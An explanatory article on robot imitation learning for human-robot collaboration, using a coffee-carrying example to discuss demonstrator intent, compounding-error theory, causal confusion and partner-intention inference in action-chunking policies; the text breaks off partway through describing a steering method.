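# Learning from demonstrations in human-robot collaboration: safe imitation when the demonstrator's intentions are uncertain

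## What a robot can and cannot learn from being shown

In learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, a person teaches a robot a task by performing it instead of writing a program. Suppose a worker wants a robot arm to carry hot coffee across a table past a seated colleague. The worker closes the gripper around a full cup and guides the arm across by hand, keeping the cup level and well away from the colleague, who has a laptop open. Sensors in the joints record the movement, and a camera records the scene. After some repetitions, the robot carries the coffee by itself, on other days and with other people in the chair.

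The recording, or demonstration, contains the wide curve but not the reason for it. The worker may have wanted to protect the colleague or the laptop, or may have found the arm easier to push in a curve than in a straight line. The reason hardly matters while the table looks as it did during the teaching. But if the laptop is gone or the colleague has moved to the other side, the robot has to carry hot liquid near a person based on a guess about what the worker wanted.

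The worker who teaches the robot is the demonstrator. The colleague who works with the robot when it uses the learned behaviour is the partner. One person can be both, but the robot cannot know what the partner is about to do now just from having learned what the demonstrator wanted last week.

### Sharing a workspace

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot with built-in limits on power and force, meant for work alongside people. Cobots made up 10.5% of the 541,302 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2023, according to *how robots work alongside humans* from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. In a 2024 survey of European working conditions, 10% of respondents in industry reported cobots at their workplace, according to EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work. Safety standards are phasing out the name. Manufacturing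 Dive reports that the latest revision of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, attaches safety to the "collaborative application" and no longer to the machine. The change is reasonable because the hazard depends partly on what the robot is handling, and an arm that is harmless when it holds a block of foam can hurt someone when it holds a full cup of coffee.

People and robots share work in a few main ways. In turn-taking, the robot does its step after the person has done theirs. *Learning to Assist* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a task like this, in which a person puts a coloured block into a fixture and the robot fetches a matching block. In a handover, one passes an object to the other. In a second task from the same paper, the robot passes bolts and screwdrivers to someone assembling a small chair, and takes the screwdrivers back at the end. In joint carrying,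 the person and robot hold the same object and each has to give way to the other's movement. Many cobots do none of this, and EU-OSHA, drawing on the robotics federation, notes that in most of today's applications people and robots work side by side on separate or successive jobs. The coffee scene also starts that way, but becomes a handover when the colleague reaches for the cup.

### Three ways to give a demonstration

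The worker in the scene used hand-guiding, or kinesthetic teaching, in which a person moves the robot's arm and the arm's sensors record the path. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a demonstrator and a robot rarely have the same build, so someone has to translate a human movement before the robot can execute it. Roboticists call this mismatch the correspondence problem. Hand-guiding eases it because a path recorded on the robot needs much less translation.

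In teleoperation the demonstrator drives the robot from a distance, with a joystick, a virtual-reality controller or a second "leader" arm that the working arm follows. Some systems send the contact forces back to the demonstrator's hand. However, Tsuji, Kato and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* that the machine's own dynamics get in the way of skilled movement.

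The demonstrator can also do the job with bare hands in front of a camera. This doesn't interfere with the demonstrator's skill, but the video records no robot actions or forces, and Tsuji and colleagues observe that the hand often hides the point of contact. Video is plentiful, though. *Learning Human-Intention Priors from Large-Scale Human Demonstrations for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes turning unlabelled recordings of people into 2.2 million training episodes.

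### Copying the action or inferring the aim

A state describes the situation at one moment, including where the arm, the cup, the colleague and the laptop are. An action is what the robot does next, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. A real robot seldom has the full state, so it works from camera images and joint positions, which are called observations. A reward function gives states or actions a numerical score, which is high when things are as the person wants them.

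Behaviour cloning learns the policy directly. It treats each recorded moment as a question with a known answer: in this state, the demonstrator did that. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make the average squared error small,

J(θ) = E[ ‖π_θ(s) − a‖² ],

where s is a recorded state, a is what the demonstrator did there, and π_θ(s) is what the policy would do. Nothing in the formula refers to coffee, colleagues or laptops. If the demonstrator swung left, swinging left is correct.

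Inverse reinforcement learning goes after the reward function. In its simplest form the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour:

R(s) = w₁ · (levelness of the cup) + w₂ · (distance from the colleague) + w₃ · (distance from the laptop).

The method looks for weights that give the demonstrated paths high scores, and the robot then plans its own path to score well with the same weights.

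The two methods behave differently if the colleague moves to the other side of the table. A cloned policy trained only on demonstrations with the colleague on the right has no example to follow, so the robot may swing left as before, now straight at the person. A robot with the correct reward function swings right instead, though no one showed it that movement. This advantage depends entirely on inferring the correct reward. If the method has put the weight on avoiding the laptop instead of the colleague, the robot will plan a route around the laptop and past the colleague's elbow.

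The phrase "apprenticeship learning" has a broad and a narrow sense. Broadly, it means any learning from watching an expert. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used it for the narrower case in which nobody can specify a reward function, so the machine infers one from an expert's behavior. They used driving as an example, because a driver balances speed, following distance and lane changes without being able to write down how much weight each gets. They later worked with Adam Coates to apply the approach to helicopter aerobatics.

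### From a pendulum to pretrained models

Researchers knew early on that copying would not be enough. In 1997 Christopher Atkeson and Stefan Schaal had a robot arm learn to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration. The robot moved its hand quite differently from the person because its hand and grip were different. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) concluded in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* that, for robots that work beside people, even a safe demonstration may produce a learned movement different enough to need its own safety assessment. The guidelines then in draft expected experts to assess each task in finished form before anyone used the robot, which is hard to do if a worker teaches it a new task in the middle of a shift.

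Lee (2017), in *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, found researchers working on gaze, gesture and speech, and on ways for robots and people to read each other's intentions. Only a few had tried deep learning on collaborative tasks. Lee attributed this to the difficulty of building a large enough dataset when robots differ and people want to teach them different things.

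Researchers have since built such datasets, at least for robots working alone. The Open X-Embodiment collection pools more than a million recorded movements from 60 datasets and 22 kinds of robot (Tsuji and colleagues). Developers use data like this to train vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. Each training example combines images, a sequence of actions and a sentence naming the goal (*LA4VLA*, 2026). Robots using VLAs or related models that predict future video can now fold clothes, insert connectors, set a table and prepare coffee, according to the survey of earlier work in *HuGe* (2026).

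A robot still needs fresh demonstrations for each new task. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) calls collecting them the dominant cost of putting a learned policy into a factory. In that project, with BMW, a robot had to pick soft foam covers out of a bin and place them in a row. After two hours of guided demonstrations, it completed the last stage in 31 of 40 trials, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026). That failure rate is tolerable with foam. Companies are also moving the teaching onto the shop floor. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) describes robots that workers show a task, watch and correct on the spot.

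There is less evidence on work with a partner, but it is encouraging. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a VLA called π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of each task. In ten runs of the block task and ten of the chair task, it completed every step with a partner who had not taken part in the training. A model without the general pretraining completed the chair task in only one of the two possible assembly orders. The two models also differ in design, so pretraining may not fully explain the difference in results.

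Most such policies predict a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, and carry out part of it before predicting again. The number of actions carried out from each chunk is the execution horizon. In that comparison, a chunk held 16 actions and the horizon was 8, at ten actions a second, so the robot moved for 0.8 seconds on each prediction. Chunks make movement smoother, but if the colleague leans forward just after a prediction, the policy cannot respond for most of a second.

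### What the demonstration leaves open

More data and larger models have not removed the difficulty in the coffee scene. A robot that has only the demonstrations to learn from is uncertain about at least four things.

A single demonstration can leave the person's goal uncertain. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes a scene with a mug, a laptop and a person, in which one path might mean "stay close to the person", "avoid the laptop", both, or just "move in curves". Its simulation has five features: distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. For each feature, a user may want more, want less, or not care. That makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 without the one in which nothing matters. One demonstration rules out some of these but leaves many possible.

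A robot can also learn the wrong lesson when the demonstrator is inattentive. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, imagine a demonstrator so occupied with keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions that the distance to the laptop varies from one trip to the next. The robot concludes that the laptop is unimportant and later passes uncomfortably close to it. Their model assumes that people choose better movements more often than worse ones. In it, a feature's effect on the data depends on how much the feature matters to the person multiplied by how consistently the person attended to it. When this product is near zero, the robot cannot tell from the data which factor was small. More demonstrations of the same sort don't help, because they repeat the same inattention. The room can cause the same problem, because if the laptop never moves during the teaching,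 even an attentive demonstrator has little chance to show what to do about it.

An attentive demonstrator who knows exactly what they want may still fail to produce it, and being good at a task does not make someone good at driving a robot through it. Someone who has carried coffee for twenty years may still be clumsy with a joystick. They may slow down beside the colleague out of caution or because they are having trouble with the controls, and the robot should copy the slowdown only in the first case. Averaging over many demonstrations reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it does not correct a fault that every demonstrator shares.

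The last is goodwill. A demonstrator could record a harmful movement on purpose, and behaviour cloning would reproduce it as faithfully as a good one, since the squared error doesn't depend on the demonstrator's intent. This is more plausible with pooled collections, where the team that trains the model has never met most of the demonstrators, than in a workshop where everybody knows who taught the robot. People filmed at their ordinary work may mean no harm, but they weren't teaching a robot or thinking about who might later work with one.

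A demonstrator may guide a robot close to a colleague because they wanted a short route, forgot the colleague was there, misjudged the controls, or meant to frighten someone. The recording could be identical in each case, but the sensible response ranges from copying the demonstration to discarding it.

### The partner's intention

The partner's intention is also uncertain while the robot is working. For example, a colleague might be reaching for a cup or a laptop. Xu and colleagues treat this intention as a hidden variable. In effect, their policy averages over the partner's possible intentions, weighting each by its probability given the camera images. They assume that the current images contain enough information to determine the intention, but note that the signals can be subtle.

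Their set-up also shows how easy it is to confuse the demonstrator with the partner. During training, one person sat at the table as the partner while a second drove the robot. The policy therefore learned to imitate the driver's reading of the partner's intentions, including any times the driver guessed wrong or moved late.

*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world. Uncertainty about what the demonstrator wanted is mostly epistemic. The demonstration is over, and someone may still be able to ask the demonstrator. Uncertainty about what the partner will do next is partly aleatoric, because the partner may not have decided yet, and the robot has perhaps a second to respond.

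### What "safe" can mean

*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives several overlapping definitions of safety rather than a single one. For a robot working beside a person, the simplest is that the person is not injured. Engineers express this as limits on contact force, how fast it rises and how long it lasts, and safety standards specify the permissible force and pressure. These limits address harm from the arm itself, but they do little to stop a robot carrying hot coffee from scalding someone it has barely touched.

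Safety can also mean avoiding damage to objects. Here the robot depends more on what it has learned, because a general standard for robot arms cannot list which objects on a particular table are fragile. Demonstrators mostly record successful attempts, and Zhang and colleagues add that VLAs have little to learn from in this respect because recordings of failures and near misses are scarce.

A robot can also stay within every force limit and still pass so close to someone's face that they flinch. People differ in how much distance they find comfortable, and the demonstrator's comfort is poor evidence of the partner's, especially when the demonstrator was holding the arm and knew where it would go next. EU-OSHA lists stress and misplaced trust among the risks of working with cobots, and asks that a robot's movements be visible and predictable to people nearby.

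Finally, safety can mean avoiding unwanted side effects. To keep clear of the colleague, the robot might carry the cup over a stack of drawings, or stop where its arm blocks the way out of the chair. The worker who taught it would have done neither, but probably never thought to show the robot that it should avoid them.

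## How small copying errors grow

Behaviour cloning trains a policy on the states that the demonstrator visited. Once the robot carries the coffee by itself, its own actions determine which states come next. Suppose the policy moves the gripper a few millimetres too far left. The next camera image shows the cup slightly off the curve the worker taught, in a position that few recordings contain. The policy predicts less accurately there, so the next movement takes the cup further off the curve, and the image after that resembles the recordings even less. This growth of small copying errors is called compounding error. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the demonstrations and those the robot encounters in use.

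*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes how small errors grow when a program learns to steer a car in a video game from screen images. A simple linear predictor could match the driver's steering, and it did almost as well on new recordings as on those used for training. It still failed three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra recordings fixed this, because a good driver stays near the middle of the road and so records very little about what to do at the edge.

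Most machine learning never meets this problem. A program that mislabels one photograph has no influence on which photograph comes next.

### The classical bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the loop can get. Let H, the horizon, be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. The expected total cost J then satisfies

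J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + εH².

One factor of H comes from the H steps at which the robot could make its first mistake, each with probability about ε. The other comes from the fact that a mistake can leave the robot in unfamiliar states for the rest of the task, at a cost of up to 1 per remaining step.

Suppose a task lasts ten seconds at ten actions a second, and the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's once in a hundred steps. Then ε = 0.01, H = 100, and the extra cost is at most 0.01 × 100² = 100. This bound is uninformative because a 100-step task cannot cost more than 100 anyway. Lowering the bound to the cost of a single bad step would require an error rate of one in 10,000 steps. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound.

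*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems where the cost does grow with the square of H, so the weak bound isn't just the result of a crude proof. In one of these problems, due to Matti Kääriäinen, a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. With ε = 0.01 and 100 items, independent errors would give one mistake on average. When the program predicts from its own earlier predictions, the example's formula gives about 29.

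How much copying errors grow depends on whether mistakes can be repaired. Suppose the demonstrator, taking over after any single wrong action, could always limit the resulting cost to u. Ross and colleagues show that the robot's total extra cost is then at most uεH. With u = 3, this is 3 in the coffee example, instead of 100. However, ε must now be the error rate in the states the robot itself reaches, which ordinary demonstrations do not contain. Interactive methods such as DAgger address this by having the demonstrator label those states with the correct actions.

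### When actions come from a list

For some years the H² term was a standard reason to think that plain behaviour cloning could not handle long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it can do much better if it trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the demonstrator's action. Their bound is

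lost reward ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest total reward the task can give, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of demonstrations, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 14% of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals H, so the loss grows in proportion to H instead of H².

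The proof analyzes whole runs instead of single steps. The policy and the demonstrator follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is in control. This removes distribution shift from the calculation. Longer demonstrations give a wrong policy more chances to make a mistake, but they also provide more evidence for ruling it out during training.

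This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, whose bound takes the error ε as given. Foster and colleagues study how far n demonstrations can reduce that error. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance did not get worse as the horizon grew.

The result requires that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own, that the policy use the same parameters at every step, and that the demonstrator always do the same thing in the same state. People seldom meet the last condition. The worker with the coffee, for example, probably starts the curve a little earlier on some trips than on others. When demonstrators vary, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with H² in the worst case.

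A robot arm raises a more basic difficulty, because its actions are continuous. A chess program can pick exactly the expert's move, but an arm that should move 20 millimetres will move 20.1 or 19.8, and will never match the demonstrator exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner's average error falls as 1/n while its probability of an exact match stays at zero. By the measure used in the two earlier analyses, this learner is wrong at every step, so ε = 1. Rounding the movements to a fixed list doesn't solve this, because the rounding errors can compound too.

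### When actions are continuous

With continuous actions, the size of an error matters, and so does whether it grows or shrinks at each step. Suppose an error of 1 mm grows by a factor of 1.1 at every step. After 50 steps, or five seconds, it is 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times as large, about 12 cm, so a robot that should have passed the colleague's arm at a comfortable distance could hit it. With a factor of 0.9, the same error would shrink to a few thousandths of a millimetre. Engineers call a system stable if disturbances die out in this way.

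Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can grow exponentially even when the robot is stable both by itself and under the demonstrator's control. They use a strict definition of stability, in which the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially over time. The demonstrator in their theorem is deterministic and smooth, meaning that a slightly different state leads to a slightly different action. The learner sees only the demonstrations and does not know exactly how the system responds to commands.

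The theorem covers imitators with "simple" policies, meaning that the action depends only on the current state, the average action changes smoothly with that state, and any randomness is the same in every state. For some tasks, such an imitator can copy the demonstrator very accurately in the states the demonstrator visits, but its performance in use still falls short of the demonstrator's by at least a constant times 1.05^H times that small copying error, up to a ceiling. For H = 100, 1.05^H is about 131.

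The result holds regardless of training method, including for behaviour cloning and for inverse reinforcement learning without further practice on the robot, and even for a learner that knows the true cost function. A robot that infers the worker's aim can work out which side of the colleague to pass on, but that inference alone does not stop the errors from growing.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Suppose the recordings show the robot moving forwards and backwards but never displaced sideways. In the first system, a sideways displacement would grow by a factor of 1.4 per step if a coupling with the forward motion did not limit it. In the second, the displacement changes sign and shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step. Each system's demonstrator would cancel a sideways displacement at once, by pushing −1.4 times the displacement in the first system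 and +0.9 times in the second. Neither demonstrator needs to do this in the recordings, so the learner cannot tell which system it is dealing with.

If the learner copies the forward and backward commands faithfully, it also cancels the coupling that kept the first system stable, so it needs some response to sideways displacement. For a small displacement, a smooth policy's response is approximately a times the displacement, where a is a constant. Each step then multiplies the displacement by 1.4 + a in the first system and by −0.9 + a in the second. These factors always differ by 2.3, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.15 or more. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the displacement grow by 15% per step in both systems. Sending no commands would have kept both systems stable, but the robot would not have done the task.

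The full proof also needs a source for the robot's first sideways displacement, so it adds a region where the demonstrator's actions follow a complicated curve that no finite set of demonstrations determines exactly. The robot's small error in that region causes the displacement.

The result is worse if the system is unstable without the demonstrator's control. In systems with enough dimensions, the error can then double at every step, whatever the training method or type of policy. These are worst cases, and a given robot arm may not behave this way, but low error on held-back recordings can't rule it out. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained ordinary behaviour cloning on a simulated version of their stable system, error on held-back data fell during training while performance in use got worse. Random commands did better than every learned policy because the system's own stability kept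 their effects from building up.

### Ways out, and what they require

The theorem does not apply if the policy is not simple or the data are different, and one of these conditions often holds for current robots. Many execute action chunks, which are sequences of commands issued without observing the new state. During a chunk, the policy therefore cannot react wrongly to its own small errors, and those errors shrink if the system is stable.

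Diffusion policies offer another way to limit the growth of errors. They produce an action by starting from random noise and refining it in stages, which allows the randomness to vary with the state. A simplified example from Simchowitz and colleagues shows why that can help. A policy that does not know which of two opposite corrections is right chooses one at random at every step. It usually finds the right one soon, and the error disappears. The chance that it has guessed wrong every time after ten steps is about one in a thousand, but in that case the error has become very large. That risk may be reasonable for a robot alone in a cage, but it is a poor one to take beside a person. A further theorem shows that errors still compound under smooth policies with more general randomness, though potentially much less.

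Demonstrations that spread out around the usual path in every direction can help even a simple policy, because they show how the demonstrator recovers from small displacements. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, with enough spread, the error of plain behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to H, as long as the demonstrator's control is stable and the policy is smooth and already accurate on the demonstrations. Fifty nearly identical trips with the coffee lack this spread, so a slightly unsteady worker who keeps correcting the arm may teach the robot more about recovery than a perfectly steady one.

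In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove guarantees for two of these ideas. For chunks, they show that the total error in use is at most a constant times the copying error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. This requires the system to be stable without the policy's corrections, and the chunks to be consistent with some possibly inaccurate model of the system that the policy would keep stable. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the stability constants, so fairly short chunks can be enough.

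To benefit from predicting a chunk of actions, the robot has to execute more than the first one. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations to predict various numbers of actions, then varied how many the robot executed before predicting again. Executing a few more actions raised the success rate far more than predicting further ahead did. Very long chunks lowered it again, and at 20 actions per second, even 32 actions meant about a second and a half without a new observation. The demonstrator was a trained policy that saw the full state and always took the same action in a given state. The gain therefore can't have come from compensating for missing information or a demonstrator's changing habits, which are common explanations for why chunks work.

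Chunks helped in that task because the policy commanded positions and a fast low-level controller moved the arm to them, so the system the policy controlled was already stable. Chunks failed badly in a simulated running robot without such a controller. Even where they keep the arm steady, they delay its response to a partner.

For systems that are not stable by themselves, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise while collecting the data. The robot executes the demonstrator's action plus a random push, but records the action that the demonstrator intended. About half the demonstrations stay free of noise. If the system and policies are smooth, the demonstrator's control is stable and the pushes are not too large, the total error in use is at most proportional to

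(H/σ²) × (copying error on the mixed data),

where σ is the size of the pushes. The error therefore no longer grows exponentially with H.

In 300-step simulations of the running robot and of a humanoid, this method did about as well as methods that repeatedly return to the demonstrator for corrections. Recording the disturbed action instead of the intended one ruined performance in the running task when the noise was large. The clean demonstrations also matter, because noise keeps pushing the robot off the normal path, and a policy trained only on noisy runs may never learn what to do when the robot is on that path.

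It is less clear how to add this noise when the demonstrator is a person. The demonstrators in these simulations were programs that gave the right action immediately in any state. A worker guiding an arm by hand needs time to react to a random jolt, so the recorded correction will be late. Jolting an arm that holds hot coffee next to a colleague would also be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues note that equal noise in all directions may be undesirable for very dexterous robots. Using an empty cup with no colleague nearby would make the data safer to collect, but the demonstrations would then lack the person whose presence matters most.

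### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also fail at the first step, before errors have had time to grow, because it has learned to rely on the wrong cue. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee while a bowl always stands next to the cup. The teacher knows that only the cup matters, but the robot may learn to locate the cup by the bowl. It then grasps the cup correctly in every training example but misses when somebody moves the bowl. Testing on held-out recordings from the same table would not reveal the fault, because the bowl is next to the cup in those too.

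Researchers call this causal confusion, after *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In one of the best-known examples, from driving, a policy that can see the car's speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped, because in the recordings it nearly always does. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with the related case of a policy that sees past observations and learns to repeat its previous action. A robot that works with a partner could easily learn to do the same. If the worker holds the arm still while the colleague's hand is in the way, almost every waiting step follows another waiting step. Repeating the previous action then predicts the recordings very well, so the robot may keep waiting after the hand has gone, or keep moving after it has come back.

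Large pretrained models have this problem too. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites findings that general-purpose robot policies tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction, and that vision-language-action models (VLAs) react very little to changes in the instruction's wording. One proposed explanation is that the dense stream of images outweighs a short sentence. More data may not help, since the same paper analyses a case where the policy's input already contains a term it has to predict, and copying the input then solves the training problem exactly, however many demonstrations there are.

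Inferring a reward function does not avoid the problem either. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which the robot learned a reward from people's choices between pairs of movements. The robot still confused causes with things that merely occurred alongside them after many comparisons.

According to the survey, the original remedy trains policies for many assumptions about which inputs matter, then uses targeted interventions to find the right one. The 2019 paper tested it only in fairly simple synthetic settings. Later methods are less demanding. The copycat paper's method targets one known false cue, the previous action, and needs no trials on the robot during training. OREO hides whole objects at random during training so that the policy can't depend on any one of them. *GABRIL* (2025) uses gaze data to steer the policy towards what the demonstrator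 was looking at, and improves OREO when the two are combined. Gaze would help with the bowl, but not with a laptop that the demonstrator overlooked.

According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, nobody has yet shown that a fix for one form of causal confusion works on another. Researchers also disagree about what causes the failures, and some attribute them to distribution shift caused by the policy's own actions. The cause determines which demonstrations are needed. The worker should demonstrate from positions off the usual path if the policy lacks examples of recovery, and has to move the bowl if the policy relies on it. Doing both takes little effort, at least when someone has noticed that the bowl might matter.

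### A person in the scene

Unlike a cup that the robot has put down, a human colleague keeps moving. A hand moving at half a metre a second travels 40 cm in the 0.8 seconds that Xu and colleagues' robot spent on each prediction. The camera also captures the person's position, posture and clothing, so even a perfectly executed movement can end in a state that no demonstration contains.

People also differ: one colleague reaches for the cup early, while another waits until the robot has stopped. The theorems above assume that the system responds to the robot's actions in use as it did during the demonstrations. A new partner changes that response, and results about copying accuracy on the old partner's data don't account for the change. Recording several partners makes the data more varied, but Xu and colleagues' 20 successful runs with a new partner provide little evidence about how the robot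 would perform with unusual partners.

The colleague's reactions are harder to cover in demonstrations. When these were recorded, a skilled worker controlled the arm, and the colleague responded to that worker's movements. When the policy controls the arm and it drifts slightly towards the colleague, the colleague may lean back, put up a hand or hurry to take the cup. Both the arm and the person then make the next image unfamiliar. If the policy handles that image badly, the colleague reacts again. Recording more partners with the same skilled worker would not show these reactions, because the policy's mistakes cause them.

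People can also stop an error from growing, for instance by taking the cup and putting it down. But a designer can't rely on this the way they can rely on a stable position controller, which brings the arm back towards the commanded position every time. A startled person might steady the cup once and knock it over the next time, so chunks that keep the arm on course do not reliably keep the arm and the person together on course.

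### Close to the demonstrator, or safe

These results all compare the robot with the demonstrator. Ross and Bagnell's bound holds for any cost between 0 and 1 per step, so an engineer could choose a cost that represents injury. The bound would still limit only how much the robot's cost exceeds the demonstrator's. If the worker regularly swung the cup over the colleague's keyboard, a robot that copied the worker without error would do so too.

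Zhang and colleagues measure the squared distance between the robot's states and actions and the demonstrator's, and cap it at 1 for each step. Passing 5 cm further from the colleague than the worker did therefore counts the same as passing 5 cm closer. Because of the cap, a harmless detour and a violent collision also count the same once both are far enough from the demonstration. Because the error is averaged over many runs, a policy that is usually excellent but very occasionally dangerous can score better than one that is always slightly clumsy.

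Bagnell draws a similar distinction for driving, where the real goal may be to avoid crashing rather than to steer as the teacher did. One alternative he describes is to train on an estimate of how hard it would be for the teacher to recover from each mistake. In the coffee example, an error of a centimetre towards the colleague's hand would then count heavily, while being a centimetre too high would count for almost nothing. Somebody would have to specify how hard each recovery would be, because the recording of the worker's movements does not show it.

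## When the policy must guess what its partner intends

When the robot in the coffee scene works with its colleague, rather than mostly keeping clear of them, the right action depends on what the colleague wants. If the colleague is reaching across the table for the coffee, the robot should hand over the cup, but if they are reaching for the laptop, it should hold the cup still. The two reaches may look the same for the first half-second.

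*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) grades robots by how much they have to work out. A reactive robot knows the person's goal and how they will pursue it, a collaborating robot knows only the goal, and a robot at the highest level knows neither. Most of the robots discussed below know the goal, such as building a chair, but have to infer which part the person will attach next.

### Averaging over intentions

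Xu and colleagues write the policy of such a robot as

π(a | o, l) = ∫ π(a | o, l, z) p(z | o, l) dz.

Here o is what the robot observes, l is the instruction, a is the robot's action or chunk of actions, and z is the partner's intention, which no sensor measures. π(a | o, l, z) is the probability of each action for a robot that knew the intention, and p(z | o, l) is the probability of that intention given the observation and the instruction. The integral sums their product over all possible intentions.

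Suppose the images make it 70% likely that the colleague wants the cup and 30% likely that they want the laptop. The policy averages the action probabilities for the two cases, so it hands over the cup with probability 0.7 and holds it still with probability 0.3. A policy trained on squared error would instead average the movements themselves and push the cup 70% of the way towards the colleague, which is wrong in both cases. Diffusion policies and similar models avoid this by drawing one of the options at random.

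Even with perfect probabilities, a robot that draws at random will often do the wrong thing, and the formula doesn't account for how much harm each mistake could do. A person who was 70% sure would probably wait a moment, because holding a cup too long does little harm, while pushing hot coffee into a moving arm may do a lot.

It also describes how the trained policy behaves, not a calculation inside the network. Training compares only actions, so the network has no separate estimate of p(z | o, l) for an engineer to read. The probabilities reflect how often each intention occurred in the demonstrations. If the colleague wanted coffee nearly every time, the policy will tend to treat an ambiguous reach as a request for coffee.

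### Blocks, a chair and a radio

Xu and colleagues tried this on three assembly tasks. In the block task, a purple block means the robot may fetch either of two colours, which tests whether the policy retains both options. In the chair task, the robot must recognise whether the person is starting on the seat or the back, because the two need different bolts and tools. The third task, assembling a radio, has two tool handovers, eight part handovers and two steps that the robot does alone. Demonstrations of the radio task took five and a half minutes on average.

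The table shows the averages over ten runs on the blocks and chair tasks, after 100 demonstrations of each, for π0.5 and a diffusion transformer without general pretraining.

| | Blocks: steps completed | Blocks: time | Chair: steps completed | Chair: time | Chair: wrong choices per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion transformer | 95% | 120 s | 50% | 318 s | 5.9 |
| π0.5 | 100% | 71 s | 100% | 121 s | 0.1 |

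The transformer had trouble with the chair largely because it misjudged what the person intended. It made nearly six wrong choices per run, such as picking up the wrong screwdriver, and it also fumbled the tools and bolts.

Pretraining seems to have taught π0.5 to handle objects but not to work with people. After only 20 demonstrations of the radio task it made no manipulation errors, yet it needed up to 60 before its handovers became reliable. Each figure comes from five runs, so 60 is a rough estimate.

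### How waiting turns into an early start

Xu and colleagues noticed that the robot sometimes offered a tool before the person had put out a hand. They traced the fault to action chunks.

Suppose that in a demonstration the robot holds a screwdriver and waits. At second 10 the partner puts out a hand, and 0.3 seconds later the operator starts to move the robot's arm. Training pairs each image with the next 16 actions, which cover 1.6 seconds, so every image after about second 8.7 is paired with actions that include the start of the handover. At ten images a second, that makes 13 images in which the partner's hand is still on the table but the training target includes a movement towards the person. These images look just like the 87 before them, so the policy learns that in this situation the robot sometimes waits briefly and then moves towards the person.

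Xu and colleagues call this action leakage. When a chunk spans a change in the partner's intention, the policy learns to associate the later action with the situation before the change. During the demonstration, the robot moved because the partner reached out. In use, the partner may never reach out, but the robot carries out the chunk without checking again. Even a small false start can end in an unwanted handover, because compounding error then takes the arm to unfamiliar positions.

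Carrying out fewer actions from each chunk helps, since the robot then often makes a new prediction before it reaches the movement. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the change can fall anywhere in a chunk, and predicting more often makes the arm jerkier.

Action chunks became popular partly because a policy that predicts one action at a time can freeze during a pause, as if it had learned to repeat its previous action. A policy that predicts several actions at once can learn to wait a while and then move. This works when the robot can choose how long to pause, but here the length of the pause depends on the partner.

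### Steering the robot back to waiting

Xu and colleagues propose changing how the robot picks its actions without changing the trained policy. Before use, a clustering algorithm finds the positions in the demonstrations where the arm waited. Each position gets a radius based on how widely the arm's positions spread around it.

When the arm is within such a radius, the policy generates 16 candidate chunks instead of one. Like a diffusion policy, π0.5 refines its chunks in stages, and at each stage the program estimates where each candidate would leave the arm. It gives the candidate a score r between 0 and 1, which is high if the arm is near the waiting position now, would end the chunk near it and would not drift away in between. The program then redraws the 16 candidates with a preference for high scores, so that they come approximately from

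π_steered(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(λ r(a)).

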